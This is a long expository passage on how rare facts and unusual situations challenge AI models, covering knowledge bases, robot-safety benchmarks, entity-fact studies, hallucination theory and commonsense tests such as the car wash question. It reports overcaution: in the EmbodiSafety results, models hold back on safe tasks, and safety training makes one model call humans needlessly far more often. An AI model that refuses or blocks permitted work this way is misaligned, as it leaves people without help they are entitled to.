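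Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models that differed in size and training. More computation did not improve how well the models handled position or time, and it helped only slightly with negation. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall either. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because many combinations of object and colour are also rare. But a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to a horse because the colour looks much the same on both, whereas a scene before a football match looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

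An experiment with human writers supports reporting bias as the cause, because they included the missing information far more often when asked for it. Kamath and colleagues asked people to describe 100 pictures. When the instructions came from an existing dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% described a relation in time. When the instructions asked for such information, the figures rose to 52% and 44%.

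It is less clear whether this is enough to fix the models. Raising the share of counting examples from about 7% to 39% in a small additional training set improved one model's counting accuracy from 50.7% to 54.4%. Some systems whose makers do not disclose their training data did far better. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6% on position but only 64.7% on negation. Those results rule out reporting bias as a permanent limit on such models, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from deliberately collected data.

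### Four ways to collect the missing facts

#### Writing them by hand

An expert can add a fact to a knowledge base even if no text has ever stated it, so in principle neither reporting bias nor rarity in texts is an obstacle. Cyc, the largest such project, began with a ten-year plan to encode 400 encyclopedia articles and everything a reader needs to know to understand them. Its team seems to have dropped that goal early. By 2015 the version for researchers held 500,000 concepts and five million facts, more than twice as many as the public version. Davis and Marcus could not determine what fraction of common sense this covered, or even how much of it concerned common sense rather than specialised subjects like medical records.

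Hand-coding treats a rare fact like any other, which is also a weakness, because the fact about the cockroach takes as much work to enter as the fact that people have eyes. Somebody also has to think of it first. General rules reduce the work only if the program can apply them reliably. Hand-coding is still subject to some reporting bias, because people choose what to enter. Gordon and Van Durme retell a story from Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, that the program once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its knowledge base were.

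#### Mining the web

Programs that collect facts from web pages are much faster, but they usually treat repetition as a sign of truth. Knext extracted 327 statements that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, so in this case the more common statement was correct. But a true statement that occurs only once looks just like an error. Feldman described the same difficulty for single training examples. People rated 480 of Knext's statements and gave better ratings to those it had found at least twice than to those it had found once, but further repetition made no difference.

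By January 2015, NELL had collected 89 million candidate facts and assigned high confidence to about two million of them. It assigned full confidence to the claim that someone called "stephen" had moved to California. The collection included thousands of amphibians but not a single poem. Since poems are common, the gaps in such a collection need not match what is rare in the world. A program of this kind can miss a common category because of how it searches, so nobody can assume that it covers common cases before rare ones.

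#### Asking the public

Crowdsourcing avoids one part of reporting bias, because volunteers will state an obvious fact if asked. In 2014 Davis and Marcus queried a crowdsourced collection for things made of wood, and most of the top results were sensible, such as tables, chairs and pencils. A web-mining system had returned "this one" and "all".

But volunteers don't draw the distinctions that reasoning requires. ConceptNet, a network of facts from the public, lists both "cake" and "cook" as useful for satisfying hunger. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot that concludes from this that it should fricassee the cook. Volunteers are also a poor source of unusual cases. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) cites psychological research showing that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, and argues that this makes it hard for them to think of rare cases. For example,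 someone listing reasons not to use a glass will probably mention cracks or dirt long before a cockroach inside it.

#### Generating them with language models

Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, accepts that no list of everyday facts can be long enough. Choi led a commonsense project at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence whose collection, ATOMIC, held more than 1.3 million everyday rules and facts in plain English. ATOMIC contained nothing about people who stack kindling and logs. Yet when given "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", COMET, a language model trained on ATOMIC, predicted that Gary wanted to start a fire and had probably needed to get a lighter first. The example was a response to a criticism from Gary Marcus, and a single success is little evidence of how often COMET was right.

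Choi concludes that there is no sharp boundary between knowledge and reasoning. Understanding what Gary is doing requires remembering what people do with kindling, and a conclusion that someone draws often enough becomes something they remember. This fits the footnote about the waiter, since a robot that has removed insects from many drinks may no longer need to infer anything.

Choi's colleagues later had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write a new version of ATOMIC. According to Choi, this version was larger, better and more diverse than the one people wrote. But a language model also learns from text that people wrote, so synthetic data can pass on the gaps in that text. Kamath and colleagues found that training text written by GPT-4 rarely mentioned time or absence, and often got left and right wrong when it described positions.

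Language models have a further problem with rare facts, because they learn to produce probable text. *In Search of the Long-Tail* reports that telling GPT-4 to use less frequent terms did not make its statements less probable on average. The paper's method, LINK, avoids this problem by starting with a rule with blanks. One rule is that a person can't eat a dish if one of its ingredients is a type of something they are allergic to. LINK fills the blanks one at a time. A language model proposes values, a second model rejects false ones, and a third ranks the rest so that LINK can keep the least probable.

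LINK used 417 rules to produce 54,000 improbable statements and as many probable ones. Crowd workers judged 84% of its statements correct, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and 56% for ChatGPT when those models filled in all the blanks at once. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones. It succeeded on 23.6% of the probable statements and 18.7% of the improbable ones, a relative drop of 21%, while people scored 83% and 82%. The gap between GPT-4 and people is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 had to answer 13 differently worded versions of each question correctly, while people answered one version using a search engine. The drop from probable to improbable statements is better evidence that rare cases are harder for GPT-4, although the model is now several generations old.

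Much of the rarity in LINK's statements comes from unfamiliar names. For example, if a clarinet barely fits in a bag, an upright piano won't fit. The rare version of that statement replaces the instruments with two drums, the pandeiro and the dhak. In the waiter example, LINK could turn a rule about insects in drinks into statements about cockroaches, earwigs and weevils, but someone would first have to think of the rule.

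### The waiter in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use vision-language models to choose a robot's actions, so the waiter would no longer depend on a list of facts like Cyc's. To test how well such models understand everyday hazards, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). It deals with safety rules that are too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They designed it to cover the long tail of situations on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

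Sermanet and colleagues built part of the benchmark from hospital injury reports, which a language model turned into situations with instructions to judge. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. They also had a model write rules of conduct from unsafe scenes. With the best set of rules, a model agreed with people's judgements in 84.3% of cases. An automatic procedure for amending rules raised agreement for one set from 68.7% to 80.6%, and it tended to make rules more general. This partly supports the view that the waiter needs broad principles more than a rule about cockroaches. Context still matters, since cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a butler.

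#### Answering questions about hazards

For the second version of ASIMOV, released in September 2025, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*) drew on a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from emergency departments. These reports avoid some of the reporting bias of ordinary texts because hospital staff record an injury whether or not it makes a good story. They still leave out near misses and things that are merely disgusting, so a cockroach in a wine glass would seldom appear. The reports could also show how often one kind of safety knowledge is needed in real life, but Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the types of injury to cover more unusual ones, so their scores don't show how often a model would fail in an ordinary home.

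In one written scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to choose the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on such questions. They did worse at judging what a proposed action would do, where the top score was 74%. Their accuracy in recognising risks was also lower on video than on text, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5, 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and only a modest amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

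Another test gave the models a robot's physical limits and had them point to suitable objects in a picture. For instance, the robot might need both arms for anything over 10 kilograms and be unable to lift more than 20. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A model can evidently learn that heavy things are dangerous to lift and still be unable to tell from a picture which things are heavy. Training on only 200 more examples reduced this weakness in one of Google's robotics models, which then broke the rules less often than any of the others.

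#### Noticing them

Most of these questions alert the model to a possible danger, but the waiter has to notice the cockroach when the guest has mentioned only wine. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the waiter's situation with 416 everyday scenes, some in pictures and some in written logs of a person's day. The model had standing instructions to act as a reminder assistant. Without being asked a question, it had to warn the person of the right danger before anything happened.

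Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best of 36 models, gave the right warning 71% of the time for pictures and 64% for logs. Yuan and colleagues repeated every test 16 times. Gemini recognised 55% of the dangers in the pictures all 16 times and the others in only about a third of attempts on average. Most models recognised far more dangers at least once in the 16 attempts than they did in an average attempt. They often had the necessary knowledge but didn't reliably use it. This is the second difficulty with the footnote's proposal that the robot infer the fact when it needs it.

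Even this test gives models some help, because an assistant's job of warning people implies that it should look for danger. Every scene also contains a danger, so the scores don't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

#### Deciding what to do

The newest results include false alarms. In *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), Cui, Zhao and colleagues gave models a robot's task and either one picture or a sequence. A model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. When given a sequence, it could also correct a mistake or call a human. To be fully right, it had to choose the right type of response, identify any hazard and propose a workable next step. The table gives results for three existing models and for a small one before and after extra safety training.

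| Model | Fully right, single pictures | Fully right, sequences | Went ahead when it shouldn't have, sequences | Held back when it was safe to go ahead, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7 billion parameters, built for robots) | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
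| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 seldom overlooked a hazard completely. On single pictures, it chose the right type of response in 72.6% of cases and also identified the risk in 69.6%, but it was fully right in only 56.1%, so it failed much more often at proposing a workable step than at recognising the danger. Human experts who relabelled a sample agreed with the reference response in more than 90% of cases, which suggests that the low scores are not mainly due to ambiguous questions. A robot waiter using this model would probably not serve wine in a glass with a cockroach in it, but it might also hesitate over a clean glass. RoboBrain has the opposite fault and would usually pour the wine despite the cockroach.

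Robots' recordings contain few dangerous events, and staging them would be unsafe, so Cui and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write scenarios from combinations of settings and risks, and used a video generator to produce the scenes. The resulting hazards may be more familiar than those in a real kitchen. If newer models share GPT-4's bias toward probable statements, tests of this kind will leave out some of the strangest situations.

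Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 further examples. Afterwards, it stopped going ahead with dangerous tasks in the sequences, but it held back on more of the harmless ones. It also called a human in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have fixed the problem itself, up from 7.1% before the training. For example, a robot waiter that found a cockroach in a wine glass might call a human instead of fetching another glass.

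## Rare facts about particular people, places and things

Researchers have measured the long tail most thoroughly for facts about entities (particular people, places, organisations and things), such as when someone was born, who designed a bridge or where a museum is. Questions about these facts usually have one short answer, and researchers can search a model's training data for the names in the questions.

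Unlike commonsense knowledge, these facts are arbitrary and can't be derived from other knowledge. The robot waiter can infer that a glass with a dead cockroach in it is unfit for wine, but nobody can infer a stranger's birthday. Anyone who hasn't stored the birthday or found it in writing has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

Each arbitrary fact therefore takes up memory. Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that general knowledge narrows an institution's founding year to about 500 possibilities, so storing the right one takes about 9 more bits. A million founding years need a million such entries, whereas the single rule that dirt spoils a drink covers any number of drinks.

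Many questions require both arbitrary facts and common sense. For example, whether Dante could have owned a printed book depends on two arbitrary dates, when he died and when the printing press was invented, and on the commonsense rule that people can't own things invented after their death.

### Counting documents about Dante and Florence

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to trace a model's factual knowledge back to its training data. They used a program to identify the entities mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text, then counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

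Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand 300 documents that had been counted as relevant to a trivia question. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Though rough, the count of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not harder in themselves.

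To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which they had removed many documents, but hardly changed on those for which they had removed few, because the first model couldn't answer those questions either.

Adding more text of the same kind seemed unlikely to help much, because five separately collected bodies of text largely agreed on which facts were common and which were rare, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose only with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The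 paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. Extrapolating so far is risky, but nobody could build a model of either size.

### What newer models know

Researchers can count exposures to a fact more exactly when they invent the facts and insert them into the training text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) did this with small models of 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues make learning look slower than it is, because they include documents that mention an entity but not the fact. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures.

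The thresholds vary with the model and the text, but real models clearly need more than the one example that Hutter's lookup learner needs. One explanation, from the survey by Badhe and colleagues, is that a rare fact causes only a few adjustments to a model's parameters, and later training on common material can overwrite them. However, frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model learns and retains. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forgot some facts that occurred more than 1,000 times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer.

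Average loss can hide failures on rare facts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* compares ordinary training with a method that saves computing resources by storing numbers in only four bits. On invented facts, the four-bit method's loss was 0.32 nats (a unit of loss) higher when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 nats higher when each fact was weighted by how often it occurred.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of frequency and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and a program checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in the main analysis, the number of parameters and the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation in quality, which was scored from 0 to 1. A topic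 with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher in the middle of the range. Within most model families, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22.

Better training can evidently fit more reasoning into the same number of parameters, but not many more arbitrary facts, such as founding years. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and excluded any whose answer a model could compute. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size across 93 open models. But among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that the model size needed for a given level of performance on reasoning tests halves about every three and a half months.

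Models sometimes fail on rare facts because they can't recall something they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and the least visited fifth.

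| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning first, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled after reasoning, if stored | about 96% | about 83% |

Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap even though the questions required no multi-step deduction. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, because it helped with far fewer of the facts that a model had not stored.

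These results make the estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters look too pessimistic for much of Wikipedia, but even the subject of an obscure Wikipedia page is better known than much of what people might ask about. In Li's test, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A model that lacks a fact can guess or answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often a model will be wrong if it always guesses.

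Suppose the training text contains many true statements of people's birthdays, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. At best, the model remembers every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, it has no information favoring any of the 365 dates, so its guess will almost always be wrong. Its error rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which is the probability that the next question is about someone the text never mentioned. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of statements about people who are mentioned only once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

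The theorem adds three corrections:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the first two corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a 20% share implies an error rate of at least 18% − δ. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after a model's initial training on text, because otherwise simply rescaling its probabilities would reduce the loss.

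The 18% is a minimum. A model that needs dozens of exposures to learn a fact will also be wrong about many birthdays it has seen once or twice.

The argument covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala, who made an earlier version of it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for a model to make such errors in arithmetic, where the answers follow a system. One assumption behind their version, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, is that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for common sense, since anyone with general knowledge can tell that a guest is much more likely to refuse a glass with a cockroach in it than to accept it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the robot waiter to get this wrong.

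A model can avoid errors on unknown birthdays by declining to answer. Its answers then no longer match the statistics of the training text, so δ is large and the theorem allows an error rate of zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
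| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The second model gave no more correct answers than the first but made about a third as many false statements. A ranking by accuracy would still put it second. Kalai and colleagues argue that such rankings encourage guessing, and propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

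Models must also be able to detect when they lack the relevant knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that don't exist, found that models treated them much like real but rare ones.

### The same rules with better-known and obscure names

Questions that need both a fact and a commonsense rule can show whether rare entities also disrupt reasoning. In *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) replaced the famous entities in existing true-or-false questions with obscure ones. One original question asked whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were presidents. The new version asked whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. Both questions require comparing the two people's terms of office.

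The score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 88% to 67% on questions and from 93% to 71% on claims, though it still answered nearly all of them. In its answers to the questions, the share of correct facts fell from 95% to 69%, and the score for valid reasoning fell from 100% to 83%. Besides using less familiar names, the researchers had reworded questions and made some harder, for instance by naming a person born in a city instead of the city. The drop therefore reflects both rarity and extra steps, and does not by itself show that unfamiliar names impair reasoning.

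A follow-up, *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026), removes much of this problem by using the same commonsense rules for better-known and obscure entities. The dataset has 15,000 questions, such as why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. There are three acceptable answers: An is not a South Korean citizen; An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979; and Choi did not become president through a public election.

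The researchers built the questions in three steps:

1. They collected commonsense rules from earlier datasets and had GPT-5.1 propose similar ones. Two people reviewed the proposals, and only rules that both accepted stayed in.
2. They turned each rule into a question with blanks and searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for people, places and events that fitted. One rule says that people don't need a visa for an event in a country that exempts their nationality. The search then has to find a person, an event and two countries that meet those conditions.
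3. Two people examined the database entries for each question and listed other valid explanations. An explanation counted only if both had found it.

They then split the questions in half by how many statements Wikidata has about the entities. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched at least one of the listed explanations.

| Model | Better-known entities | Obscure entities | Drop in percentage points |
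|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

Every model did slightly worse on obscure entities. On average, the models failed on 50% of the questions about obscure entities and 48% of those about better-known ones. With 7,500 questions in each half, chance could produce a difference of about 1.5 points, so the drops for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 may be due to chance. Rarity therefore accounts for only a small part of the errors, and the error rate depends far more on the model than on how well known the entity is.

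The small drop may understate the effect of rarity. There is no gap in popularity between the two halves, so many "better-known" entities are hardly better known than the obscure ones. The form of the question also helps a model that lacks the facts. A model asked why An couldn't have voted for Choi is told that An couldn't, and can guess that An was too young or a foreigner. A true-or-false question gives no such hint. Such guessing would fit another result, that even answers with a correct explanation often contained invented facts, especially when the entities were obscure.

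Missing facts plausibly explain part of the drop, but the high error rate on better-known entities needs another explanation. Toroghi and colleagues attribute it to weak causal reasoning. The models may have failed to connect facts they knew, but the test doesn't check separately whether they knew them. Some answers marked wrong may also have been valid explanations that the two annotators hadn't listed, and there is no human score to show how often that happens.

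A more informative test would supply the facts and vary only the names. *MemoReason* (2026) took 100 documents, replaced the real names with fictitious ones and asked questions about the contents. If familiar names help a model reason, accuracy should fall most for the documents whose original names were most common. In an open model with 7 billion parameters, the fall in accuracy had no clear relation to how common the names were (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). This is limited evidence that how often a model has seen a name matters little once the facts are supplied.

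### Looking the fact up

Retrieval supplies a model with facts by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the model's input. The model then needs only one document that states a fact, instead of dozens that repeat it in the training data.

Kandpal and colleagues first tested the ideal case, giving models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. It became higher for rare facts than for common ones, as it had been for people. They then used an ordinary keyword search to supply the three best-matching paragraphs. This also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, with the largest gains on rare facts. The search was slightly worse at finding rare facts, so some of the long-tail problem remained.

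Retrieval works well for a birthday because the question contains a name to search for and a page about that person may state the date. If no page does, the model can again only guess or answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy-based scoring rewards guessing in that case too.

On CommonWhy, looking things up helped much less. One system, KGR, had GPT-5.1 draft an answer and then corrected its claims against Wikidata, which contains every fact the questions require. It scored 62.3% on better-known entities and 56.2% on obscure ones, compared with 60.5% and 57.1% for GPT-5.1 alone. The system may have looked up the wrong facts, since choosing what to look up itself takes common sense. To explain why An couldn't have voted for Choi, for example, one must first realise that citizenship and dates matter.

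Retrieval is harder still for the robot waiter, because the robot has to notice the cockroach before it has any reason to search. There may be no page about a cockroach in a wine glass, and because of reporting bias, a page that describes one may leave out what the waiter should do. A search could still find a general hygiene rule, such as replacing contaminated glassware. The robot would then have to work out that the rule covers a dead cockroach but not the larva in a bottle of mezcal.

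## Unusual everyday situations as tests of language models

A short written question can test common sense by describing a situation that few people have met but most adults can judge at once, without looking anything up. When a language model answers wrongly, one explanation is that the situation is rare, so the model has read too little about it. Another is that the situation resembles a common one with a different answer, and the model gives that answer instead. The long-tail argument is about rarity, so if resemblance causes most of the errors, they are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem.

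### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, though the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some commenters connected it with the frame problem, a classic AI problem about how a program can tell which of the many unstated facts matter to a task.

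Four days after the post, Felix Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive", the correct answer. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

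The models were right in 106 of the 530 repeated runs, or 20%. Guessing would have given about 50%, but most of these models picked the same wrong option ten times in a row. Their reasons were nearly always that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

Some right answers had bad reasons. On the first run, Perplexity's model Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but recommended walking.

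Wunderlich also had the data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Respondents saw two buttons and no further context, so some may have clicked without thinking. Still, the question evidently misleads many people too, even though it seems trivial to anyone who knows the answer.

#### Was the question unclear?

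Some people blamed the question's wording. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't say where the car is, and the person asking might want to walk over first to check the queue.

The models' explanations make this a poor defence. They compared walking and driving as ways to travel 50 metres, and rarely considered where the car was. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through, which is impossible if the car is still at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

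IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the models that failed were typically small or had extended reasoning switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky thought the question tested whether a model can work out what a user intends. Both thought a model shouldn't ask for clarification every time, because users would soon find it annoying.

A model's instructions can matter as much as the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when its only instruction was to follow a structured reasoning method called STAR. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt written for a commercial product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and six of 20 with another. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed in all three conditions.

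### BrainBench

One question can't show how widespread a weakness is. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, with each category based on a different kind of mistake. For example, if the internet connection is down, should you google a solution or call the provider? If a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, should you walk or sail there?

Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 39.7% (GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) and 80.3% (Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning). They did worst on two categories, averaging 40% on each: questions where an object has to be present, as with the boat, and questions where someone tries to observe a thing that isn't visible from where they are. In every run, all eight models got the same three questions wrong, and there were ten questions that they all got right.

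Extended reasoning added only about three percentage points to the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It seemed to help in some categories and hurt in others, but those differences are based on very few answers. *BrainBench* reports ten runs per question in its text, but its tables count 300 answers per model, which would be three runs. If the tables are right, each model gave 15 answers per category, and the 6.7-point drop in Claude Opus 4.6's score on questions about absent objects with extended reasoning was a difference of one answer.

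Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not test any people on them. The car wash result makes this a serious gap. If people scored 75% on BrainBench, the best model would be ahead of them. Tang also chose the categories from known failures of language models, so the scores don't show how often models get everyday questions wrong in general.

### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

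SimpleBench is an older test of the same type that has some human results. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. A model's score is its average over five runs.

| Date | Best model then listed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
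| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The scores up to November 2025 come from SimpleBench itself. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks AI benchmarks in a newsletter, recorded the June 2026 score, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives the leaderboard as of 8 September. GPT-6 Astra Pro was then just behind Claude Fable 5.1, at 86.5%.

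The best models now score above the human average of 83.7%. However, that average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if their 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is therefore too small to show that it is better than people at these questions, but people no longer have the large advantage they had in 2024.

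Random guessing among six options would get about 17% of the questions right. Among the weakest models on the list, GPT-4o got 17.8% and GPT-4o mini got 10.7%. As with the car wash question, a score below chance suggests that something in the questions made a wrong option attractive.

### Rare questions and misleading questions

A question can be rare without being misleading, or misleading without being rare. These examples show the four combinations.

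| | The usual answer is right | The usual answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common in texts | Should I walk or drive to a café 50 metres away? | Lily pads double in area every day and cover a pond on day 30. When did they cover half of it? |
| Rare in texts | Should I walk or drive to a harpsichord shop 50 metres away to buy strings? | Should I walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have my boat repaired? |

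Neither rarity nor misleading resemblance alone explains why models struggle with the boat. They don't struggle with the harpsichord shop, which is also rare, or with the lily pads, which also have a misleading resemblance.

Language models seem to have little trouble with puzzles in which people underestimate exponential growth, such as the one about lily pads. These were the easiest category in BrainBench, with an average of 95%. Tang suggests that this is because the training data contains many classic examples. A familiar puzzle can apparently stop misleading models because they have also learned the right answer.

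There is less evidence about questions like the one on the harpsichord shop. The closest evidence comes from tests that replace common names with rare ones but keep the reasoning the same. In CommonWhy, the models failed only about two percentage points more often on questions about obscure people and places. GPT-4's performance dropped more on LINK's improbable statements, but GPT-4 is an old model. These tests suggest that rarity alone does limited harm to current models' performance when the usual reasoning still applies. They are weaker evidence about strange situations, because an obscure name does not make the situation itself strange.

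Many tests use cases that are both rare and misleadingly similar to common ones, so their results don't show which property caused a failure. The Chinese technology site Huxiu published one such test in *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* ("After 1,350 pictures, GPT-6 Astra narrowly wins", 2026). Nine models each drew 150 words or phrases, and other models guessed what the pictures showed. Ordinary words scored between 70 and 87, but scenes that defy expectation scored 34 at most. Most guesses for a mouse chasing a cat were wrong, and no model guessed a cat cleaning up a person's droppings. Both scenes are rare, and both reverse the roles in a common scene. The scores also don't show whether the model that drew the picture or the model that guessed made the mistake.

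#### Changing only the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the misleading detail while leaving the rest of the situation alone. They used seven open models, whose software reveals the exact probability of each answer, and calculated a score:

score = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

The test used the same 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash question and for a question about a trip to a coffee shop. A score of zero means that both answers are equally likely, and a positive score means that walking is the more likely answer.

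As the distance grows, the sensible answer changes from walking to driving for the coffee shop, but it is always to drive for the car wash. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car wash score should be negative at every distance and show no trend. Instead, in all seven models, the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need to bring the car only moved the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount.

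Six of the models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away. They switched to recommending driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, when the distance outweighed their tendency to suggest walking.

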